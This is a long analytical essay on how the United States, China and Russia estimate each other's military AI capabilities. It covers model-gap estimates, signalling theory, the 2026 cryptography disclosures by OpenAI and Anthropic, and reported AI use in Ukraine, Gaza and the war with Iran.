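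The Pentagon's most recent public account of Chinese AI models came out just before Christmas 2025 and mostly describes 2024. A year's delay would matter little for missile building, but in AI it means the account predates most of the models now in use.

The same report describes a Chinese attempt to look stronger. During exercises around Taiwan in May and October 2024, China used official accounts and fake accounts posing as Taiwanese citizens to exaggerate the PLA's capabilities, according to DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China's military notes Beijing's progress on LLMs* (2025). The exaggeration targeted Taiwanese morale and was not specifically about AI. Still, an American analyst has reason to treat Chinese displays of drone swarms with some of the suspicion that Khrushchev's boasts deserved.

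The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up to monitor China, published more recent evidence in its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) on 18 November. According to a summary by SANA, the Syrian state news agency, the commission found that PLA exercises in 2026 used AI to recognise targets, divide them among weapons and advise commanders. China also showed off a swarm system called Atlas and the Jiutian, a large aircraft that can release and coordinate small drones. These are signs of real activity, but the PLA chooses to publicise exercises that it expects to go well.

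### A lead measured in months

Analysts often measure the gap in models by how long ago the leader had a model as good as the follower's best one today. In May 2025 the security company Recorded Future estimated that Chinese generative models were three to six months behind American ones and thought the lag was shrinking. Epoch AI estimated that downloadable models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, October 2026). Sebastian Raschka calculated from general benchmark scores that the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, December 2026).

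These figures can both be right, because a model can be closer to the frontier in general reasoning than in finding software flaws. The cyber figure is probably more relevant to a military reader. Neither recent estimate includes unreleased models. The true gap is wider than three months if American companies hold back more than Chinese companies do, and narrower if they hold back less.

A lag in months is also a poor measure of how much the gap matters, because the same lag means a larger difference in ability when progress is faster. If the best models gain 10 points a year on some test, a follower six months behind scores 5 points lower. If progress speeds up to 40 points a year, the same six-month lag becomes a 20-point gap.

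Differences in how quickly armies adopt new models can even reverse which country is ahead. If American models were three months ahead, but the US Army needed 18 months to get a new model working in its artillery units and the PLA needed only 12, American gunners would be using models 18 months behind the American frontier, while Chinese gunners would be using models 15 months behind it. If the two delays were swapped, the American lead in the field would be nine months, three times the lead in models. Nobody outside the two armed forces knows the real delays, which surely vary between units. A government that assumes a three-month gap between models also holds between armies could therefore be wrong about which army is ahead, as well as by how much.

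Chinese military researchers have used leading OpenAI and Anthropic models to train AI for defence, according to *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, July 2026). This suggests that the researchers thought the American models were worth copying from. It also means that part of any American lead in models passes to China.

### The DeepSeek surprise

The clearest recent misjudgement of Chinese AI was to underestimate it. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a little-known company from Hangzhou, released R1, a model that reasoned through problems almost as well as OpenAI's best public system. Many in Washington had assumed that limits on exports of advanced chips would keep Chinese laboratories further behind than they were. A week later Nvidia, which makes most of those chips, lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day, and President Trump called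 DeepSeek a wake-up call for American industry.

DeepSeek had hidden very little. In late December 2024 it had published a technical report on V3, the model from which it built R1, stating that V3 had trained on 2,048 Nvidia chips, of a type weakened to comply with American rules, at a cost of about $5.6 million. Specialists noticed, but investors and most officials did not learn of it for another month. So a rival's capability can surprise a government even after the rival has announced it, if the people who understand the announcement don't make the decisions.

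Many commentators at first overestimated what DeepSeek had achieved, treating $5.6 million as the full cost of matching American AI. DeepSeek's report had said that the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments. The figure also excluded the company's other hardware and its staff. Within a few weeks, the same observers could move from thinking that China was far behind to thinking that it had made American spending pointless.

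R1 was free to download, so outside engineers could replace both impressions with measurements within days, whereas belief in the missile gap lasted four years. But they learned very little about the PLA from R1, and if the PLA has made a similar advance in targeting software, no public release will correct mistaken estimates of it.

### How outsiders study the Chinese military

Much of the best public research on Chinese military AI starts from procurement notices, in which a PLA unit asks for bids or names a winning supplier. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, has used them most systematically. Its *Harnessed Lightning* (2021) examined nearly 350 AI contracts from 2020. This work led to an estimate that the PLA was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's,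 new report says* was still quoting that figure in December 2026. In April 2026, CSET again used procurement documents and concluded that the PLA was actively seeking advanced Nvidia chips, according to SANA's summary of the commission's report.

A procurement notice is good evidence of what a unit wants, but not of whether the supplier delivered it, whether it worked, or whether anyone used it. The most secret programmes presumably do not advertise, so a count of notices can miss the best Chinese systems and include many that failed.

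Research papers show what problems Chinese engineers are working on and how far they have got in the laboratory. Patents are less helpful, partly because China can keep those on defence inventions secret. Recorded Future found that China led in patents in many industries, but the company could not tell which country was using AI more widely. Satellite photographs help only with hardware. The consultancy behind the CBS story pointed to pictures showing that a Chengdu aircraft factory had expanded between 2019 and 2024, probably to build J-20 stealth fighters.

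Some of the most useful witnesses have met Chinese forces in person. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman 2026), a CSIS study of whether the PLA is ready for battle, drew on officers and officials from the United States, Australia, India, Japan, the Philippines, Taiwan and elsewhere who had dealt with the PLA at sea, in the air and on land. A pilot who has watched a Chinese crew react to something unexpected knows things that can't be learned from contracts. But these encounters take place in peacetime, and the crew may have switched off its best equipment or been ordered to keep well back.

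China has made it harder to do this work from documents. In the spring of 2023 CNKI, the country's main academic database, cut off many foreign subscribers from dissertations, conference papers and statistical yearbooks. Other providers restricted foreign access to company records and procurement documents around the same time. In May *The Wall Street Journal* reported that American think-tank studies based on such material, including CSET's work on military technology, had helped prompt the restrictions. CSET's 2026 study shows that some of this material is still available.

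These limits hide some facts and make the remaining evidence harder to interpret. If the number of visible AI contracts falls by half, the PLA may be buying less, or it may have moved its purchases out of sight. Inlow's team had to choose between similar explanations in 1960 when it could not find the Soviet missiles. An analyst inclined to worry will assume the contracts are hidden and treat each new restriction as further proof. Analysts could also err in the other direction, because Beijing may be leaving open the sources it is happy for foreigners to read.

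Classified intelligence presumably fills some of the gaps, though outsiders cannot tell how many. American officials speak publicly about Chinese spying more often than about US spying. In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*).

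### How China and Russia see the gap

China publishes nothing like the American threat assessment, so foreigners have to infer its view from official papers and journals. Its 2019 defence white paper, *China's National Defense in the New Era*, warned of "technology surprise" and a growing generational gap in technology, and said the PLA still lagged far behind the world's leading militaries.

Chinese specialists have been fairly frank about the obstacles. Sam Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), a CSET review of dozens of Chinese journal articles, found that defence experts described several technological problems that could keep the PLA from using AI well. The commission's 2026 report cites Chinese researchers who say that a shortage of realistic and varied data is holding back the systems uncrewed vehicles use to perceive their surroundings. They hope to learn from the performance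 of Russian drones in Ukraine. The phrase "peace disease" is also Chinese, and refers to the habits of an army that has not fought a major war in decades.

These articles probably make the PLA look weaker than it is. A researcher who writes that the PLA lacks data may be asking for a larger budget, much as the US Air Force had a budgetary reason to find Soviet missiles. Authors can also discuss a general shortcoming in print more safely than a secret success. The PLA's parades and exercise videos, however, make it look stronger than it is, and averaging the two impressions would not necessarily give an accurate estimate.

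American estimates of Russian AI focus more on its use in battle than on the quality of its models. Defense One reported that the 2025 threat assessment paid particular attention to Moscow's pioneering use of AI against drones. A year later, Gabbard's list of advanced Russian systems designed to cancel out American advantages included counterspace weapons, hypersonic missiles and undersea capabilities, but not AI. Russia has no model developer in the same class as the leading American and Chinese companies. But it has been testing its software against a capable enemy since 2022, which China has not done, so a ranking by models alone would probably underrate Russia. Vladimir Putin's 2017 remark that whoever led in AI would rule the world shows how important he considered the subject, but doesn't indicate where he thought Russia stood.

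### Is there an imagined gap in military AI?

The bomber and missile gaps are documented errors because historians can compare the American estimates with reliable counts of what the Soviets had. DeepSeek's release also exposed a misjudgement, but about commercial models. It is reasonable to suspect that Washington, Beijing or Moscow has the military AI balance wrong, but no public evidence establishes this, because nobody outside those governments can compare what leaders believe with what the forces can do.

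The old incentives to overstate a rival's strength are back. In December 2026 the Long Term Strategy Group, a Washington defence consultancy, estimated that China had spent $158 billion on military equipment in 2024 and the United States $152 billion. CBS News published the finding while Congress was debating a $1.5 trillion military request. In the same week President Trump, arguing for that money, wrote that China was spending more than $4 trillion on its military. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated China's military spending in 2025 at $336 billion, about a twelfth of Trump's figure.

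The consultancy's estimate is more careful than that, but it depends on a disputed method. China does not publish detailed military prices, so researchers adjust its spending for the lower cost of goods and labour there. La Nouvelle Tribune's *La Chine dépense plus que les États-Unis en achats d'armements* (2026) reports that other scholars reject this adjustment and consider the Chinese figures inflated. One of them, Michael Swaine of the Quincy Institute, said the result exaggerates the threat. The $6 billion difference is under 4% of either total, so a small change in the assumed prices would make the US total larger again. Estimates of AI spending are even less reliable, because much of the money goes to salaries and shared computing that budgets do not list as AI spending.

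China could also make the opposite error and underestimate what the US military can do with AI. American companies, officials and newspapers publicly report failures, including the government systems on which a 20-minute task took four hours. A Chinese analyst collecting these stories could conclude that the US military was getting very little from its models. In 1959, the reports of American rockets exploding on the launch pad were also accurate, but the United States was probably already ahead.

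## Announcements and demonstrations as signals

When a government boasts about a weapon, its rival has to judge whether it would have made the same boast without having the weapon. Khrushchev's missile boasts fooled Washington for a while, and claims about military AI are even harder to check.

### When to believe a claim

In the bargaining example, B does not know whether A has a secret AI system that raises A's chance of winning from 50% to 75%. Suppose A announces that it has one. How much B should learn from this depends on how many states without such a system would have said the same. If all of them would, the announcement is cheap talk and B should ignore it. If most of them would find the announcement too expensive or risky to make, it is a costly signal. In the table, every state with the system is assumed to announce it.

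| Share of states without the system that would make the same claim | B's belief afterwards, if it began at 50% | B's belief afterwards, if it began at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| All | 50% | 20% |
| Half | 67% | 33% |
| One in ten | 91% | 71% |

With the earlier figures, B makes the offer that guarantees peace only if it thinks the chance that A has the system is above about 56%. If B initially puts that chance at 50%, the drawbacks of making the claim must deter just over a fifth of bluffers, compared with more than four-fifths if B starts at 20%.

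Spending a lot of money is not enough to achieve this. Without the system, A can expect 50 from an even bargain, or 75 if B wrongly believes A has it, so a successful bluff gains A 25. With the system, A can get 65 by fighting, or 75 from an even bargain if B believes A has it, so being believed gains A only 10. If the signal cost the same with or without the system, it would have to cost at least 25 to deter a bluff, which is more than a state with the system would pay. The signal must therefore cost at most 10 for a state that has the system and at least 25 for one that does not.

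*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a CSET report by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, sorts costly signals in AI policy by how the sender incurs the cost. Some costs cannot be recovered, some arise only if the sender breaks its word, and some are incurred at the start but can be recovered later. A factory for autonomous drones might be an example of the last kind, because the investment pays off better for a state with good software. Even so, the factory is fairly weak evidence of good software, since remotely piloted drones are useful too.

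A test that the rival can check is a much better signal, because a bluffer cannot pass it. Codebreaking is an unusually clear example. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from the product is very hard, and some encryption relies on this. A state that claimed to have a fast way to find the primes could ask its rival to choose the product. If the rival chose 3,233, the answer would be 53 and 61, which anyone can confirm by multiplying. A correct answer for a 600-digit number would be convincing and would reveal almost nothing about the method, although the rival would presumably stop using that kind of encryption.

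Most claims about military AI fall well short of this standard. "Autonomous" can describe an aircraft that holds its course or one that picks its own targets, so outsiders can rarely prove that a government has lied. Most of the spending outsiders can see is on hardware, which costs about the same whether its software is good or bad.

Announcements also reach audiences other than rivals. Suppose a state would lose 30 by bluffing, more than the 25 it would gain from B. If the same announcement earns it 10 in votes, weapons orders or the confidence of allies, the loss falls to 20, which is less than the gain from B, and the bluff is worth making.

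### China's parade of September 2025

On 3 September 2025 China marked the eightieth anniversary of victory over Japan with a military parade in Beijing. Vladimir Putin and the North Korean leader, Kim Jong Un, were guests. The army displayed uncrewed combat aircraft, very large underwater drones and four-legged robots. Chinese officials said beforehand that all the equipment was made in China and in active service.

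The uncrewed aircraft passed through the parade on trucks, where a foreign analyst could measure them and make a reasonable guess at their range and payload. The parade could not show how many China has, or whether one can keep formation with a crewed fighter, let alone choose a target. In November the Chinese air force released a film of one type, the GJ-11, flying beside crewed jets. The film is better evidence that the aircraft works, though edited footage does not show how much of the flying people did from the ground.

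The parade had a large audience in China, where the war against Japan is central to the Communist Party's account of its history. President Trump called it very impressive and told reporters that the Chinese "were hoping I was watching, and I was watching". President Lai Ching-te of Taiwan responded that the Taiwanese do not commemorate peace with the barrel of a gun. Neither remark shows what American or Taiwanese analysts concluded about the drones.

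### A dogfight without a published winner

In August 2020 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, streamed a contest in which AI beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulator. The simulator gave the software its opponent's exact position, an advantage it would not have in combat.

In September 2023 AI flew the X-62A, an F-16 modified so that software could control it, in a dogfight against a human pilot in an F-16. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles an hour. DARPA and the US Air Force did not announce the flights until April 2024, seven months later. They would not say who won, but they said that the programme had made 21 test flights since December 2022 and that the safety pilots on board had never needed to take over during the dogfights.

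A rival could therefore learn that the Americans trusted software to fly a fighter safely at close quarters, a substantial achievement, but not how well the software fought. An air force may hide a victory as well as a defeat, to keep its opponents from studying how it won. Its silence about a result therefore does not suggest a bad one, as silence does in many settings where anyone with good news would publish it.

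The following month the Air Force secretary, Frank Kendall, flew in the X-62A while AI controlled it, and afterwards said that not having such technology would be a security risk. Congress was an obvious audience, since it would have to pay for the more than 1,000 uncrewed warplanes the service was planning. The Associated Press, which witnessed the flight, reported no indication that China had moved such tests beyond the simulator. In 2023, however, Chinese researchers had described a real flight in which AI beat a small drone steered by a person on the ground. The Americans may have missed this claim, doubted it, or thought that small drones did not count, and each explanation would imply a different American estimate of China.

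### Replicator and the Autonomous Warfare Command

On 28 August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defence, announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. She presented it as an answer to China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and people.

A promise is more credible when it includes a number and a deadline, because missing them is embarrassing. But the Pentagon named only some of the programme's systems, such as the Switchblade 600, a small drone that explodes on its target, and classified others, including some for use at sea. Outsiders could not add up the total, so the promise became harder to check and less embarrassing to break. When the deadline passed in August 2025, press reports put the number of systems delivered in the hundreds.

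A Chinese planner who believed the Pentagon's Replicator promise in 2023 would have prepared for a larger American drone force than the one that arrived. But it is hard to show that Replicator caused any particular Chinese decision, since China was already the world's largest maker of small drones. Because of the shortfall, Beijing may also discount the next American target, even if the Pentagon meets it.

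The United States announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026. A new command needs officers, buildings and a budget, and closing it after a year would be embarrassing, so creating one is better evidence of serious intent than a speech. Foreign analysts can also follow its appointments and contracts. But a headquarters costs roughly the same whether its drones work well or badly, so the creation of a command is weak evidence of what the drones can do.

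### President Trump on secret weapons

In December 2019 Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward that he had built a weapons system "that nobody's ever had in this country before", and that Putin and Xi Jinping had never heard of such things. Woodward published the remark in his book *Rage* in September 2020. In January 2026 Trump told the New York Post that American forces had used a secret weapon called the "Discombobulator" in the raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, then said he was not allowed to talk about it.

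Neither remark included anything that a foreign government could check. A president who often praises American weapons would probably say similar things even if there were no new one, so these claims belong near the top row of the table. Woodward's other sources confirmed that a secret new system existed, would not describe it, and were surprised that Trump had mentioned it. Their apparent wish that he had kept quiet is better evidence than his boast, although a government could stage that reaction too.

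### The cryptography statement of December 2026

On 5 December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Beijing and Moscow have reason to treat the announcement as evidence about American power, although neither company described the findings as a military capability. An intelligence agency that can break a rival's encryption may be able to read that rival's orders.

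Anthropic had been much more open about earlier results. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) named the algorithms its model had attacked, HAWK (a new digital signature scheme) and a simplified version of AES (a widely used cipher). Cryptography Engineering's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that anyone can check the attack on HAWK by running the code and seeing whether it recovers the keys. The AES result was a subtler speed-up, and experts had to examine it even with computer-checked proofs available, because a valid proof can still prove the wrong statement.

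On 30 November Anthropic published more papers, about standards designed to withstand quantum computers, which could break much of today's encryption. Outside cryptographers assessed the papers within days. According to ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*, they concluded that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations on a quantum computer would be far too few for the attack.

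The other discovery became public in stages. On 2 December the NSA said that AI companies had disclosed findings that affected some cryptography now in use, and told operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to the newer standards. It called the threat significant, but the same day it said in a joint statement with two other US bodies that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam told ITPro, in *Confused by warnings?*, that the two statements addressed different questions. Encryption that is safe enough for this week's messages may not protect a secret that must be kept for twenty years.

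Britain confirmed the discovery the next day. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, called it "new" and "valid" and said it concerned algorithms in current use, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026, The Record). He would not name the algorithms or say whether an attack would require a quantum computer. Britain had learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it and said it would remain "the domain of national security".

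In their own statement on 5 December, the companies added that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They said the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards of the US standards institute, NIST, and are unrelated to Anthropic's November papers. The companies said they had reported the weaknesses promptly to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They had since restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their strongest models. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

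Part of the timing leaked to the press. unwire.hk's *Anthropic 與 OpenAI 證實發現加密弱點 提前轉用後量子加密* (2026) cites a report by The Information that on 12 November OpenAI's Mark Chen told staff not to use the company's AI on mathematical problems whose solutions could break encryption, and moved such work to a small group. A foreign agency could reasonably conclude that OpenAI knew of something serious by then. The New York Times also reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptography research. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) noted that the joint statement seemed to confirm the companies were still running tests.

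### Who was meant to hear it

The advice from Washington and the companies was mainly for people who run computer networks, but voters, investors and governments heard it too. Before the companies identified themselves as the source, Matthew Prince, who heads the internet company Cloudflare, wrote: "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal." LBC's *Government not underestimating threat to online security, minister insists* quoted him alongside British opposition politicians, who used the warning to accuse the government of moving too slowly. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *突发！OpenAI、Anthropic再联发声明* (2026) reports that when someone asked Prince whether RSA-2048, a common form of encryption, had been broken, he replied that there were worse things, and later deleted the reply.

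Elon Musk wrote that older protocols were no longer secure, and the price of bitcoin dropped. That claim was not in the official warnings, as Segal pointed out in *What the NSA’s Post-Quantum Encryption Warning Really Means*. Axios read the companies' statement as an attempt to calm such fears, according to ČT24's *OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí zavádění pojistek před zneužitím svých systémů AI*. Bloomingbit later cited a Financial Times report that the findings do not break RSA-2048.

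The companies also had commercial reasons to care how they sounded. In September, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described both as trying to convince investors that their businesses were growing fast and governments that their models were not too dangerous. A suspicious reader in Beijing could therefore dismiss the December statement as advertising.

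The companies' actions make that reading unlikely. They had planned to replace their own encryption several years from now, but moved the work up to the first half of 2027, which is expensive and disruptive. Quantum computers would have forced them to do it eventually, so the signal is only the added expense and disruption of hurrying. But the NSA also asked the operators of America's most sensitive networks to hurry, and a British official who could have stayed vague called the discovery valid. It would be odd for all of them to go to this trouble and risk their reputations for a discovery that did not exist.

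The same actions are much weaker evidence of how serious the weaknesses are. The companies rushed, but Britain did not change its timetable. CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat* gives 2031 as the target for the highest-priority services and reports that Whitehouse considered the timeline sufficient. Britain may have judged the problem modest or thought a panicked replacement would do more harm.

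### What Beijing and Moscow can infer

The statement narrows the search for anyone who wants to repeat the discovery, because it points to mathematics rather than programming errors and rules out the NIST post-quantum standards. It also reveals that two companies reached such results separately within a few months, which suggests that a third laboratory with slightly weaker models might soon do the same. The companies noted that American laboratories are not the only ones.

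China has researchers who could try. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026), researchers in Finland and China reported on 30 November that Chinese models had helped to find 63 weaknesses, 25 of them critical, in technologies meant to protect data from future computers. The report does not show that China can match the American result, because finding flaws in recent designs is probably easier than weakening mathematics that cryptographers have attacked for decades.

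Neither government can tell from the statement whether American spies have used the weaknesses, or how long they could have done so. By urging everyone to change encryption, Washington reduced the future value of any such access, which suggests that it cared more about protecting its own networks. But CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* explains that intelligence agencies in the United States and elsewhere collect encrypted data that they hope to read later. New encryption will not protect any Russian or Chinese traffic of the affected kind that the NSA has already stored.

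China and Russia also have national standards for public-key cryptography, SM2 and GOST R 34.10, that rely on elliptic curves, as much Western encryption does. If the weaknesses are in elliptic curves, those standards may share them. Officials in both capitals have to decide whether to replace the standards without knowing if they are vulnerable.

The early reactions in China and Russia came from state media and industry specialists. *Chinese cybersecurity expert*, an article in the state-run Global Times, quoted Chen Libo of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, who saw "some cracks in the wall" but did not expect the wall to break soon. Within a day of a US statement about defence, the article emphasised China's dependence on foreign models for finding flaws and reported arguments for responding with a build-up of top-tier domestic models, tools and standards.

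Russian commentary was more suspicious. Карпенко (2026), in *Anthropic и OpenAI опубликовали совместное заявление об уязвимостях интернета*, reported the statement accurately for the state broadcaster's site Vesti, then repeated analyst Eldar Murtazin's view that Washington was using the issue to impose new standards on companies. In an earlier Vesti article, Murtazin called a real break unlikely and suggested that the new standards might contain back doors giving the US government hidden access. The suspicion has some history. RBC-Ukraine attributed continuing distrust of the NSA to leaks in 2013 about its influence on encryption standards, including a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG.

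Some Russian specialists dismissed the warning, but Yulia Voronova of the security company Positive Technologies told Коммерсантъ, in *АНБ США предупредило о низком уровне криптозащиты госструктур и бизнеса от ИИ*, that a wave of break-ins was possible, though she noted that the Americans had given no details. It makes sense for a government that distrusts both the old encryption and the American replacement to design its own, even if it is unsure whether the warning is true. So if Moscow or Beijing speeds up its own replacement, that will not prove that it believed the Americans.

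### Believing too much or too little

In a crisis, rejecting a rival's true claim is more dangerous than believing a false one, because it may lead to war rather than to conceding too much. Over several years, believing a false claim can do more damage by provoking a build-up, as belief in the missile gap did.

The errors also reinforce each other. Suppose B initially sees a 20% chance that its rival has a capability, and thinks that only one in ten states without it would claim to have it. B will then believe the claim with 71% confidence and make the offer that keeps the peace. If B catches a few bluffs and raises its estimate from one in ten to half, its confidence falls to 33%, and it will risk war with a state that is telling the truth. Exaggerated announcements are therefore harmful even when no rival arms because of them, and the harm may fall on a later government that has a real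 capability to reveal.

A rival's public response is also a message to several audiences, so it is hard to know which error the rival is making. In September 2026, Mint's *As Trump dismisses AI fears, China calls them ‘fearmongering’* contrasted China's public dismissal of American warnings about AI with an article by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. Chen named Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as new threats to China's networks, according to Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026), and used the danger to argue for tighter party control of AI. Antena 3's *„Amenință direct securitatea noastră”. Agenția de spionaj a Chinei avertizează despre riscurile* reported that officials and academics had told the Financial Times that Beijing was increasingly worried about its cyber defences. So at least part of the Chinese government seems to take American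 capabilities seriously, though state media attribute the warnings of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to commercial interests.

Beijing also rejects claims about its own strength. In November, Britain's cyber agency said China was highly likely to use AI often in hacking operations by 2028. A foreign ministry spokesperson accused Britain of smearing China without evidence, according to Global Times' *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims* (2026). China would have reason to say this whether or not the forecast was right, so the denial should hardly change anyone's estimate.

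## What use in war reveals and what it leaves hidden

A weapon's performance is harder to fake in combat than in a parade or a press release, because the enemy is trying to make the weapon fail and many witnesses see the results. If a state destroys a well-defended target, its rivals can be fairly sure it had the means to do so.

Use in war shows observers the minimum a system can do. A system that hit 80% of its targets can do at least that well against the same enemy in the same conditions. It might have done better if its owner had used every feature, and owners sometimes hold back their best tools, as the United States did when it kept the F-117 out of the 1986 raid on Libya. The minimum does not hold against a stronger enemy, whose jamming and decoys could push the hit rate well below 80%. Observers also see the results of a whole force, including its pilots, spies and missile stocks,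 and can't easily tell how much the software added.

### The Gulf War of 1991

The F-117 had been public for just over two years when it bombed Baghdad in January 1991. Iraq never shot one down, and television audiences watched guided bombs fly into the buildings they were aimed at. The South China Morning Post quotes observers who called the six-week war a "psychological nuclear attack" on China.

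The shock was reasonable because Iraq had better equipment than China. The National Interest's *What Scares China's Military* points out that Iraq flew MiG-29s while the Chinese air force relied on copies of the older MiG-21. American air power could presumably do to China what it had done to Iraq.

Within days of the ceasefire, the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, ordered the whole force to study the war. In June 1991 the party leader, Jiang Zemin, said that China lagged far behind in weapons and that some of the gaps were growing. A 1988 strategy had already shifted the PLA's focus from a Soviet invasion to smaller wars on China's borders, but had not described how to fight them. In January 1993 a new strategy told the PLA to prepare for local wars under "high-technology conditions". New doctrine in 1999 centred on the army, navy and air force fighting together. The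 PLA shed 700,000 people in two rounds of cuts. Its planners also called for "assassin's maces", advanced weapons for subduing a stronger opponent.

The new strategy came almost two years after the war, largely because the Tiananmen killings of 1989 had split the party leadership, and senior officers could not change strategy until the leadership reunited. China had taken seven years to make a comparable change after the Arab-Israeli war of 1973. A rival can therefore learn from another country's war long before its forces show any sign of it.

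Some of what impressed the world in 1991 had worked less well than it seemed. One example is missile interception, which the South China Morning Post lists among the technologies on show. President George H. W. Bush said during the war that Patriot missiles had intercepted 41 of the 42 Iraqi Scuds they engaged, but in 1992 congressional auditors found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in only about 9% of engagements. The Pentagon reported that 80% of the F-117's bombs had hit their targets, but in 1997 the auditors put the figure between 41% and 60%, which was still very good. The Americans needed six years to measure what their own weapons had done, so Chinese analysts could hardly have judged it accurately from television.

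### Self-guided drones in Ukraine

Ukraine has added AI to many of its weapons, especially drones, to help them recognise targets, steer and attack (Lonergan, Weymouth and Godek, *What Does Artificial Intelligence Really Mean for Global Politics?*). A cheap attack drone normally needs a radio link to its pilot, and jamming often breaks that link shortly before impact. With automated guidance, the pilot marks the target on a screen and the software steers the drone the rest of the way. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in 2025 that this raised the hit rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. Such figures come mainly from soldiers and developers who work with these drones and have reason to present the results favourably.

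The attack on Russian bomber bases on 1 June 2025 produced evidence of varying quality. Video of burning bombers confirmed that the attack took place. Ukraine's security service, which carried it out, said that its drones had hit 41 aircraft, but American officials told Reuters that they had hit about 20 and destroyed about 10. The service also said that when some drones lost their signal, software completed the flight along a planned route. The evidence that AI played this part is the service's own statement.

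Using a weapon in war can also let the enemy capture it. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence published the components of a Russian drone, the V2U, which it said could find and choose targets by itself. The drone carried an Nvidia computing module, which no satellite photograph could have shown. But even a captured module will not necessarily reveal how well the software works.

### Target lists in Gaza

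Israel officially disclosed one of its systems and disputes accounts of another. In November 2023 its military described on its website how Gospel, which recommends targets to analysts, helped it produce targets quickly. Lavender became known through a leak in April 2024, when the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call quoted six intelligence officers who said that it had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The officers said that it was wrong in about 10% of cases, an error rate that Israeli forces largely ignored, according to Responsible Statecraft. At that rate, about 3,700 people on a list of 37,000 would have been wrongly marked. The military denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

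Neither account shows how such software would perform against a modern army. Israel had watched Gaza's population and communications for years, and Hamas had no air force or serious air defences. A Chinese or Russian officer could learn from them how an army might organise the work and how much error its commanders might accept, but very little about finding missile launchers whose crews avoid using the radio.

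### The war with Iran

After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, leaks about the use of AI were at first more specific than official statements. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command, which ran the American campaign, had used Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles. The Washington Post's sources said that before the attack Maven, with Claude, had proposed and ranked hundreds of targets and supplied their coordinates.

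Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in a video on 11 March that AI tools were turning hours or days of work into seconds and that people would always decide what to shoot. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* noted that he did not name any system. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer did name Maven in testimony to a House subcommittee on 14 May, crediting it and a companion data platform with enabling strikes on "upwards of 13,000 targets" (Stanley 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*).

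Palantir, which builds Maven, is a third source. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* draws on the company's demonstrations and unpublished documents as well as official statements.

| Claim | Who made it | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| US forces struck about 13,000 targets in 38 days | The Pentagon | Much of the damage, but not how planners chose the targets |
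| AI cut hours or days of work to seconds | Admiral Cooper | Nothing |
| Maven proposed hundreds of ranked targets before the war | Anonymous sources, through The Washington Post | Nothing |
| The number of Maven users doubles every six months | Palantir | A little: this implies about 80,000 users, and Stanley gave "over 50 thousand" |

Even the official figures are hard to interpret. Stanley's statement describes AI as compressing targeting "from days into seconds" in one passage, and as cutting the time needed to synchronise targeting "from weeks to hours" in another. A day to a second is a speed-up of 86,400 times, and a week to an hour is 168 times. The two phrases may describe different stages of the work, but a foreign analyst would need to know which stage each one refers to.

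The number of strikes is also a poor measure of the software. American forces hit 1,000 targets on the first day. By 11 March the total was 5,500, an average of about 460 a day, and over the remaining 26 days of the air campaign the average fell to roughly 290. The pace was fastest when planners had had the longest to prepare and the most targets were left. CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase on what was possible before Maven, while Cooper, quoted in Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026), said the campaign was nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. Army exercises held before the war give better evidence of Maven's value. CSET reports that 20 people in those exercises did targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003, though the 20 were not under fire.

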